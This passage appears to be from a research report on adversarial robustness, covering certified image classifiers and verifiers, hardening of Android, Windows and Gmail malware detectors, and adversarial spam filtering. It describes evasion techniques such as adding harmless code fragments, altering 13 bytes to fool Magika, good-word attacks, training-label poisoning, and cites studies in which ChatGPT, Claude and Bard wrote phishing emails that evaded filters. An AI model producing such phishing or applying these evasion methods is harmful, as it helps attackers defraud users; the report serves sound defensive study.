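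At 8/255, SortNet had the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 40.39%, and classified 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. It relies less on a separate verifier, because its design prevents any class score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct class leads by more than twice the limit on pixel changes, no change within that limit can alter the answer. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy was 56.94%, well below AD-CERT's.

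These figures are far below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network achieves under AutoAttack at 8/255. Part of the gap comes from their much larger network and training set, rather than from the requirement of a proof. Still, nobody has proved a level of robustness close to the best measured at this limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Because it doesn't analyse the inside of the network, it is practical for much larger networks than methods that do.

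Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "cat" answers can't fall far. In the worst case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is still more than one half, and "cat" is still the most common answer, as long as

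$$d<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the certified ℓ2 distance is about 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. This matches the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, but a change within the usual ℓ∞ limit can move an image more than three times as far in ℓ2 distance.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p exactly. Developers estimate it by sampling and use a lower limit from a procedure that has, for example, at most a 0.1% chance of overstating p. The sample size limits the distance they can certify. Even if the classifier labelled all 100,000 noisy copies "cat", they could conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified distance to about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise would allow a larger distance but make the images harder to recognise.

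The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the sampling was misleading, not the share of changes that are harmful. By contrast, measures of reliability under random changes tolerate a small share of failures. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) notes that a single MNIST digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ altered versions. If one in a million were harmful, an attacker would still have more than 10¹⁹⁴ to choose from.

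In 2019, Salman and colleagues found that adversarial training with attacks on the smoothed classifier raised its certified accuracy. The certificate still applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for every answer. The original network may remain easy to fool.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, with the following results on image networks:

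| Benchmark | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, networks with up to 19 convolutional layers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, 17 convolutional layers | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified networks, deliberately hard images | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
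| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The designers of several benchmarks removed images that were easy to prove robust or to attack, so these counts are not certified accuracies. The VGG-16 result is also less impressive than it sounds, because although the network has 138 million parameters, some of the questions allowed a change to only one pixel.

The transformer benchmark shows that a verifier can sometimes prove an adversarially trained network robust. Its designers trained one of the two networks with PGD at a limit of 2/255, without any interval loss, and asked about changes of up to 1/255. Each network was the subject of 100 of the 200 questions, so at least 23 of the 123 proofs found by the verifier α,β-CROWN were about the PGD-trained network. However, both networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the PGD-trained one classified only 59.78% of unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN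 also found proofs for 66 of 72 questions about an adversarially trained object detector, whose training included a penalty on large weights. Each of those proofs shows only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object.

Verification time is becoming an obstacle even for networks trained to be verifiable. One network in the competition, also trained with a combination of attacks and interval bounds, had 66.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 83.54% accuracy on unaltered images, both higher than AD-CERT's. A wider version had higher accuracy on unaltered images (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images when checking the wider network, so that network may be the more robust of the two.

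A certificate also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Some of these may be faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers had removed the images they could find an attack on, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

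### What an image certificate covers

A certified accuracy of 65.08% means that the verifier proved the student robust around 6,508 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These proofs do not extend to new photographs, whereas proofs for some small controllers cover every state in a region. Someone could run the verifier on a new photograph, but this might take many minutes, and a proof would show only that all nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong.

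A proof at 2/255 does not cover the usual limit of 8/255, or changes such as stickers and rotations. Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if someone describes them mathematically. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 claims about images from a moving camera, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

A certificate also applies to only one trained network, and retraining can change the result considerably. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. All had about 99.4% accuracy on unaltered images. With a limit of 0.007, their certified accuracy on 100 test images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

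These were ordinary networks, tested at a limit where average certified accuracy was falling steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Networks trained for verification seem to vary much less. Over three seeds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.15 points for AD-CERT and 0.90 for an earlier method that combines PGD with interval bounds. But many published differences between methods at this limit are smaller than one point, so a lucky seed could account for some of them.

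## Did adversarial training stop malware from evading detectors?

Adversarial training has made malware detectors harder to evade, but mainly with the modifications that developers included in training. In the largest test on Android malware so far, adversarial training cut attackers' success rate to about 10%. When the researchers left half of the attacker's modifications out of training and then allowed them all, the rate rose to 91%. Some detectors have guarantees against every change of a certain kind, such as adding content to a file. Those guarantees come from proofs or from the detector's design, and they usually reduce accuracy.

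### Why small changes are the wrong limit

Image researchers limit pixel changes so that people still see the same object in the altered image. Spam also has to persuade a human reader, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) therefore defines the threat model by the kinds of modification an attacker can make, without limiting their number.

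Malware detectors rarely work on a program directly. Software first converts the program into a list of numbers called features. One feature might record whether an Android app asks for permission to send text messages. Researchers call the set of actual files the problem space and the set of possible feature lists the feature space. The distinction hardly matters for images, because altered pixels can easily be turned back into a picture, but an altered feature list may not correspond to any working program.

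Adversarial training in feature space may use feature lists that no working malware has. For example, removing the text-message permission might make a fraudulent app look harmless, but if the fraud depends on sending messages, the app no longer works. Training on such cases can reduce accuracy without stopping a real attack.

The training search may also miss real attacks. An attacker who copies code from a harmless app to add one useful feature will often add others by accident. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls these side-effect features. If the search can change only a few features at a time, it never tries a program padded with a lot of copied code.

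### Hardening Android detectors with REPLICANT

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that modifies malware in the problem space, adding fragments of code from harmless Android apps while leaving the malware's own code in place. They used reinforcement learning to train it to choose which fragment to add and when to submit the result, rewarding it for getting malware past a detector. To save time, they calculated each fragment's effect on the app's features instead of rebuilding every app.

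In the first tests, the attacker practised on a substitute detector, then had up to twenty attempts per app against the real one, which returned only "malicious" or "harmless". Across seven detectors and three sets of features, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection, counting only malware that all the detectors had caught in its original form.

McFadden and colleagues then used the attacker for adversarial training, now giving it full access to the detector. In each of fifteen rounds, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added all the evasive samples that attacker produced to the training data, and retrained the detector. For comparison, they hardened a second copy of each detector with APG, an older attack that always adds the fragment expected to lower the malware score the most. The table shows how much malware still evaded the hardened detectors.

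| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| HCC, a neural network | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| Mean of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

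The random forest trained on APG would have looked quite robust if the researchers had tested it only with APG. They attribute the difference between the two training methods to variety, because APG keeps reusing the same small group of fragments while REPLICANT produces many different variants of each program as it learns. But about half of the malware in the APG attack evaded the HCC detector trained on REPLICANT, so a more varied search doesn't always protect against an unfamiliar attacker.

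The hardened detectors did somewhat worse on unaltered apps. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the mean score was 80.4 for the original detectors, 74.8 after training on REPLICANT and 77.3 after training on APG. One linear classifier's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

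Over three years, however, the mean score was 29.5 for detectors trained on REPLICANT and 26.7 for the originals. Both scores are poor because malware and ordinary apps changed, which hurt the detectors far more than the hardening did.

### New modifications and new malware

The most important test for worst-case reliability gave the attacker modifications that the defender had not used in training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the code fragments, then gave the attacker the other half in stages. When the attacker had only the fragments used in training, 8.7% of the malware evaded the detectors trained on REPLICANT. When it had all the fragments, 91.3% did. For detectors trained on APG, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

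The additional fragments were still code from harmless apps, so the attacker didn't need a new technique. The detectors had apparently learned to handle particular fragments without becoming robust to added code in general. McFadden and colleagues also note that their success rates depend on the fragments they had collected and are not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The 9.9% success rate therefore measures robustness within a narrow threat model.

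Defenders can retrain when they discover new modifications, but ordinary updates may undo earlier hardening. In another experiment, the researchers updated hardened detectors every month with 400 new apps. An attacker trained in advance succeeded 0.1% of the time on average without the updates and 19.4% with them. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the average success rate at 0.6%, and the detectors were almost as accurate on new apps as those with ordinary updates. The attacker did not adapt to the updated detectors, so these low rates show only resistance to attacks already seen.

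### Published defences under a stronger attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested seven published Android defences and an undefended neural network. Their attacker knew everything about each defence and worked in feature space, with features that are either 0 or 1. Four of the defences added a second detector to catch altered inputs but did not use adversarial training. The attack succeeded against each of these four on more than 90% of malware while changing at most ten features.

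The three adversarially trained defences did better while the attacker could change only a few features. The table compares them with the undefended network. The last column shows the share of harmless apps that each flagged as malware when nobody was attacking.

| Detector | Attack success, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
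| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

Adversarial training helped most clearly with AT-MaxMA, which cut the success rate of attacks that change ten features from about 95% to 23%. But this helps only if changing more features is hard for the attacker. AT-MaxMA also tripled the number of false alarms, a serious problem for a service that scans mostly harmless files.

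PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second detector that looks for altered inputs. In earlier tests, fifteen attacks with no limit on changes each succeeded less than 17% of the time. Such tests made defences look stronger partly because gradient-based attacks produce fractional feature values, and rounding these to 0 or 1 can undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed a method that rounds the most heavily altered features first and stops once the malware evades detection. This method alone raised the success rate of one standard attack on PAD-SMA from 8.25% to 36.82%. Their own attack, designed for binary features, succeeded 94.56% of the time, but only 3.32% when it ignored the second detector. PAD-SMA therefore depended heavily on attackers not adapting to that detector.

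These results may overstate the danger, because some of the altered feature lists may not correspond to working apps. The attacker in McFadden and colleagues' study could only add real code fragments, which is partly why its success rate against hardened detectors was so much lower. But that rate rose above 90% once the attacker had enough unfamiliar fragments.

### Windows malware and the problem of labels

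The success of attacks on Windows malware detectors varies greatly with the detector. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five automated tools to alter real malware and published two collections, of 44,347 and 33,596 files. Of the files that EMBER, a widely used research classifier from 2018, detected before alteration, 98.35% in the first collection and 92.20% in the second evaded it afterward.

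However, EMBER was an easy target because it had detected only 42.1% of the original malware used to make the first collection. Its 2024 successor detected 97.6%. The tools rarely evaded the newer classifier, and most leading antivirus products also resisted them well. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked, so some of the files that evaded detection may be broken.

They also trained new classifiers on data that included some of the altered files. When every altered file was correctly labeled "malicious", fewer of the held-out altered files evaded the classifier, as expected from adversarial training against known tools. But when altered files labeled "harmless" made up 0.5% of the first collection's training data, evasion rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files barely changed, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the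 problem.

This matters because companies label too many files to check each by hand and may rely on other detectors for the labels. If altered malware also evades those detectors, it enters the training data labeled as harmless. In the first collection, evasion got worse when just a fifth of the added files were mislabeled.

Using several detectors makes such errors less likely. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that programs altered to evade one detector were usually much less successful against others, and that a majority vote among three detectors blocked many of them. They also found that heavy alterations can leave a recognisable pattern, which gives attackers some reason to keep changes small.

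McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can get around part of this protection by adapting. Programs prepared on a substitute detector evaded the real one 43.3% of the time. When the attacker instead used what it had learned to attack the real detector directly, with up to twenty attempts, the evasion rate rose to 78.8%. McFadden and colleagues tested one detector at a time, so a vote among several might have stopped more of these attacks.

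### The neural network in Gmail's malware pipeline

Attackers can also target a part of the system that doesn't detect malware. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type, so that PDFs go to a PDF scanner and Windows programs go to a scanner for Windows programs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker fools Magika.

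Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the parameters of the network it was using in Gmail, so the researchers had full access to it. By changing 13 bytes, they could make Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats while keeping the files valid. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and Gmail delivered it, though they had to get past other file-type checks as well.

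Even a perfectly robust PDF scanner would not have stopped this attack, because the file never reached the scanner. Adversarially training one component does not make the rest of the system harder to attack.

Nasr and colleagues then tried adversarial training on Magika, training private versions of the network on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Each version resisted attacks within its training limit better than the original did, but nearly all attacks that exceeded the limit succeeded. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit.

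This was not the strongest possible version of adversarial training, because the search for harmful changes during training ran on the public network instead of the private one. The same shortcut may also have weakened cascade training for images. Searching on the private network might have worked better within the byte limit, but it would probably not have solved the larger problem, which is that attackers can change more bytes than the limit allows.

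Google instead deployed a defence that uses a secret key and one round of the encryption standard AES to scramble a file's bytes before the network reads them. An attacker without the key can't easily train a close copy of the network to practise on. Even after training 512 substitute networks with other keys, the researchers needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

That is a real improvement, but it falls far short of worst-case reliability. The test covered only transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares files on substitute networks. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the key, or who can run many trials against the deployed system, could still succeed. Many file formats also have room for far more than 50 altered bytes. The researchers' stated aim was only to make attacks hard enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

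### Verified PDF classifiers

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early example of proofs of robustness for a malware detector. Two previous attempts at adversarial training for malware had raised the false alarm rate to 67% and 85%, which would make a detector useless in practice. Chen and colleagues used certified training instead.

They described changes in terms of a PDF's structure, a tree whose main branches hold things like pages and metadata. One property required the classifier to keep flagging a malicious PDF after an attacker inserted any content under one main branch. Another covered deletions. Even changes limited to one branch can take many forms. The pages branch alone has 1,195 yes-or-no features, which allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

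The proof works in feature space, where an attack may find a combination of features that no real PDF has. Including such combinations can make the proof harder to obtain, but doesn't weaken it. A proof that covers every combination also covers those that real PDFs can have, as long as the researchers correctly worked out which features an insertion can affect.

The verifier proved that the classifier would still flag an average of 92.27% of 3,416 malicious test files across three such properties. Its overall accuracy was 99.74% and its false alarm rate was 0.56%. That is far better than the earlier attempts, although ordinary PDF classifiers had false alarm rates below 0.1%.

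Attackers who ignored the limits could still evade the classifier, but it took more work. One automated attack needed up to 21 times as many changes to the PDF as it did against the comparison models. Chen and colleagues' proof covered only simple changes, and they considered it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to build a malware classifier that resists every attacker.

### Monotonic detectors

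Gimenez and colleagues show how to remove the limit on the amount of added content by using a monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases. If an attacker's modifications can only increase features, they can't make the program look less malicious.

Suppose a detector scores a program by doubling the number of suspicious functions it uses and adding the number of sections in its file, then raises an alarm if the score is 10 or more. A program with four suspicious functions and three sections scores 11. An attacker can't lower that score by adding harmless functions or extra sections, so the alarm stays on. The attacker could lower the score if the detector used the proportion of suspicious functions instead. If four out of eight functions are suspicious, adding twelve harmless ones lowers the proportion from 50% to 20%.

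For the general definition, let M be the set of modifications available to the attacker, and write P ⪯ P′ if those modifications can turn program P into program P′. The function φ converts a program into features, f gives the malware score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is at least τ. The detector is robust if, whenever P ⪯ P′,

$$f(\phi(P))\ge\tau\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi(P'))\ge\tau.$$

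If the modifications can only increase features, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) for every feature. A monotonic detector therefore scores P′ at least as high as P. Since the score of P was already high enough to trigger an alarm, P′ triggers one too.

This guarantee applies to every program, including ones nobody has written yet, whereas an image certificate covers only inputs close to a single image. It requires no search and no verifier. But it only ensures that the detector will keep catching malware it already catches. A detector that never raises an alarm would also satisfy the definition, so the guarantee is useful only if the detector is accurate.

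Monotonic detectors tend to be less accurate, probably because they can't use harmless content as evidence that a program is safe. Gimenez and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. They selected 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to reduce, and compared them with the several thousand features of EMBER. The last column shows how many of 200 detected malware samples remained detected under all eight attacks they tried.

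| Detector | Features | AUC | Stayed detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 40 selected | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 selected | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 40 selected | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 selected | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |

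With the selected features, the guarantee lowered the neural network's AUC by about 21 points. None of the eight attacks succeeded against either version, so someone worried only about those attacks would choose the ordinary network. With EMBER's features, the monotonic network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Many of those features are proportions, which added content can reduce, so the first step of the proof fails.

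Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector with suitably processed features. So in principle, monotonicity need not reduce accuracy. But the proof builds those features from the scores of an existing robust detector, so it doesn't show how to find a better one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover some realistic changes. An attacker with the source code may be able to remove imported functions, and replacing a function with an equivalent reduces the count of the original. Gimenez and colleagues developed ERDALT to handle such replacements. It learns from examples of attacks how to combine features. It could, for instance, add the counts of two equivalent functions, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the total. On EMBER's features, ERDALT resisted 96.0% of the attacks and had an AUC of 93.0%.

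Ordinary adversarial training did about as well in the same tests. It resisted roughly 95% of the attacks, and boosted trees trained this way had an AUC of 97.6%, slightly higher than before. ERDALT does have a proof of robustness, but the proof assumes developers know every effect the attacker's modifications can have on the features. In practice they have only a collection of examples, which may not cover new kinds of modification.

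## Did adversarial training make spam filters reliable?

Adversarial training has not made spam filters reliable against every message a spammer could write. Researchers began to model spammers as opponents in 2004, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes could fool image classifiers. For some of the resulting filters, researchers can calculate the exact worst case, but only for narrow kinds of changes to a message. Filters are still useful, largely because operators can retrain them and because one missed message usually does little harm.

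### Spammers as opponents

In the early 2000s the most popular learning filters used naive Bayes, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail and combines the counts to judge a new message. The programmer Paul Graham, who popularised the approach, argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't easily exploit it, because the most innocent words, such as the names of a user's friends, differ from one recipient to the next.

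*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that Graham-Cumming had presented at a 2004 MIT conference. In the first, random words were added to a spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through the filter. In the second, each message also contained a remote image that let the sender detect when it had arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second learning filter on the words in the delivered messages. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had identified a small set of words that would get spam past the first filter. He considered this attack impractical, and it fails if the email program doesn't load remote images.

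Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into a game with costs. In their main example, the spammer earns 20 points for each delivered message and pays one point for each added word, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The filter loses one point for missing spam and at least ten for blocking legitimate mail. Their procedure has three steps:

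1. Train an ordinary naive Bayes filter on unaltered mail.
2. For each spam message it blocks, calculate the cheapest changes that would get the message through. The spammer makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth.
3. For each incoming message, work out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and add up their probabilities.

If A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x, the new filter estimates the probability of seeing message x′ among spam as

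$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

A message now looks suspicious if it barely passes the old filter and contains several unusually innocent words, because optimally disguised spam would have both features.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on mail from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 once the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

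These gains depend on a spammer who knows everything about the old filter but doesn't know it has been replaced. The experiment therefore shows resistance to a known attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never stabilized. The spammer used certain innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then switched to others. Those words then became rare in spam, so they looked innocent again and the spammer went back to them.

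### Good-word attacks

A naive Bayes filter is easy to attack because its score is a sum:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Each word wᵢ adds to the score if it is more common in spam and subtracts from it if it is more common in legitimate mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 1. With logarithms to base 2, and counting only words that appear in the message, the scores might be:

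| Word | How common it is | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 8 times as common in spam | +3 |
| free | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| agenda | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| thanks | twice as common in legitimate mail | −1 |

An advertisement with the first two words scores 5, and the filter blocks it. Adding the other three words lowers the score to 0, so the filter lets it through. A monotonic filter, which gives no credit for innocent words, would stop this attack, but it would probably lose accuracy, as the monotonic malware detectors did. Spammers could still get past it by misspelling "pills".

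*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many words such an attack needs. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail users. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

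| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing the filter | 112 | 149 |
| Any words that helped in tests | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
| The most effective words found in tests | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

An attacker without access to the filter did best by adding words that were common in ordinary writing, such as news articles, but rare in a public archive of spam. Random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers had already used them. An attacker who could test messages changed a legitimate one into spam word by word until the filter blocked it. The blocked message was only just over the threshold, so any word that got it through when added was a good word.

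The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it was much easier to defeat with test messages because it gave some words very large weights. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help much, because Lowd and Meek presented efficient algorithms for reverse engineering filters of this kind in *Adversarial Learning*.

### What retraining achieved

Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on mail that included disguised spam, which amounts to one round of adversarial training. Before retraining, attacks using a list of 1,000 good words had made naive Bayes block 63% to 87% less spam and maximum entropy more than 99% less. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had originally blocked without any disguise.

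However, the test attacks drew on the same 1,000 words as the attacks used for retraining. Lowd and Meek only assume "and hope" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of good words, and they did not report a new search for such words against the retrained filters. Android malware detectors failed a similar test when the attacker could use code fragments that the developers had left out of training.

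Zdziarski (2008) recalled in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that most filter developers had once trusted Bayesian filters to adapt by themselves, but that machine learning had become a "cat and mouse game" between spammers and filter authors.

Retraining also lets spammers influence the filter. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test, because the filter had begun to treat ordinary words as suspicious. Some attacks of this type are very inefficient, though. Graham-Cumming tried to dilute a filter's list of spam words by sending it messages that each contained one random word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

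### Filters trained for the worst case

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trained spam filters to withstand an attacker who can delete up to K features from each message. A spammer can do this by misspelling a word so that the filter no longer recognises it. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 1, and a message scores 6. If all six points come from one word, misspelling it gets the message through. If three words contribute two points each, misspelling one leaves a score of 4, and the filter still blocks the message. Training for the worst case therefore favours filters that spread the evidence over many words.

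For a linear filter, the worst deletion is simple to calculate. Let x be the message's features, w the filter's weights, and y either +1 for spam or −1 for legitimate mail. The worst-case loss is

$$\big[\,1-y\,(w\cdot x)+s_K\,\big]_+$$

where s_K is the sum of the K features' contributions that most support the correct answer, and the brackets replace a negative value with zero. If the loss is below 1, no deletion of K features can make the filter misclassify the message. Training minimises the total of these losses plus a penalty on large weights. Unlike PGD training for images, it reliably finds the best solution, because the problem is convex.

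This is a worst-case guarantee for each message that meets the condition, but it doesn't ensure that many messages will. It also doesn't cover added words, so it doesn't apply to good-word attacks. In small tests with 50 training messages, the method made fewer errors than a standard linear classifier, even when nothing was deleted. On one author's mail, the advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

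In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the learner commits to a filter first, and the sender sees it before choosing the best reply. The sender weighs the benefit of delivery against the drawbacks of altering messages, whereas the attacker in a min-max problem simply tries to do as much damage as possible. The learner chooses the filter that minimises its own loss given the sender's reply.

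A solution to the game gives the lowest loss the filter can achieve on the training mail if the sender behaves as the model assumes, but some spam may still get through. The model assumes that the sender minimises a stated objective, which increases with the squared distance between the original and altered features. Brückner and Scheffer's theorem also requires the sender's loss to be smooth and convex, and assumes the sender can produce any combination of features, including ones that no real email has. Even under these assumptions, standard methods can efficiently find only a local solution.

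The filters were trained on samples of 400 old messages from each of four email collections and tested on newer mail. One version of the game model beat logistic regression, a standard method that doesn't model an opponent, in 57 of the 62 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. It also won 48 of 57 such comparisons against a version that assumed a purely hostile sender, although that version didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training set grew. The spam was real, but nobody had written it to defeat the new filters, so the results show better accuracy as mail changes, not robustness to an adaptive attack.

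### What RETVec added to Gmail

Spammers also disguise words with misspellings, invisible characters and lookalike letters. In 2023, Google announced that Gmail's spam classifier had a new text encoder, RETVec, to handle these tricks. An encoder turns text into numbers for the classifier. Many encoders split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelling can cause a word to be split into unfamiliar pieces. RETVec encodes the characters directly, and a small neural network gives similar numbers to different spellings of the same word.

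Google reported a 38% improvement in the spam detection rate and 19.4% fewer false positives, which are legitimate messages marked as spam. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the new encoder caught 38% of the spam that the old version would have missed. The share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, with the false positive rate held at 0.80%. The gain is useful, but these figures imply that about 8 in every 1,000 spam messages in Google's test still got through, down from about 13.

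RETVec's network learned from random typos, so this was not adversarial training. As with training on random changes to images, the typo training did little to stop attacks. In a test on news articles, three attacks that altered individual characters succeeded 71.3% of the time on average against a classifier with SentencePiece, a widely used encoder. They succeeded 45.6% of the time with RETVec's character encoding alone and 44.8% with the trained network added, so almost all the improvement came from the encoding. The training helped much more with random typos, raising accuracy by up to 15%.

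Filters can also use information that a message's wording doesn't affect, such as whether the sending server has a record of spam. Graham-Cumming notes that most Bayesian filters used message headers extensively, which contain technical details about an email. Critics objected to one early good-word test because its messages had very little header information. Google's test changed only the encoder, so it isolates the encoder's contribution well, but the announcement doesn't show how much of Gmail's performance comes from sender reputation or regular retraining.

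### Spam written by language models

A language model can rewrite a message without leaving any misspellings for a filter to detect. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a study in which such rewriting substantially lowered the accuracy of Gmail's filter, the open-source SpamAssassin and the commercial Proofpoint. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a study in which accuracy fell from 96% on ordinary spam to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. In another study it cites, ChatGPT, Claude and Bard wrote phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, and more than 70% of them evaded detection.

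Google renamed Bard in early 2024, so at least some of these tests used models far weaker than those available in late 2026. But tests of wording alone may exaggerate the danger from bulk spam, because a filter can still catch a fluent message if it comes from a server with a bad record.

Adversarial training seems to help here too, but only modestly. The same 2025 paper cites a study in which adversarial training raised a phishing classifier's F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%. That score measures average performance on a test set and doesn't limit how well a spammer could do by adapting to the retrained classifier.

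### Why imperfect filters are still useful

Dalvi and colleagues call a single missed spam message "relatively insignificant", whereas blocking a legitimate one can be disastrous. Operators therefore accept more spam to lose less legitimate mail. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000, their ordinary filter missed 165 spam messages instead of 94, even without an attack.

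Missed spam is also easy to notice and correct. The recipient can delete it and report it, which gives the operator a labeled example for retraining. Spammers usually need to deliver a great many messages to make money, so a defence that works for only a few days can still cost them a lot. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages may be worth sending to reach ten million inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

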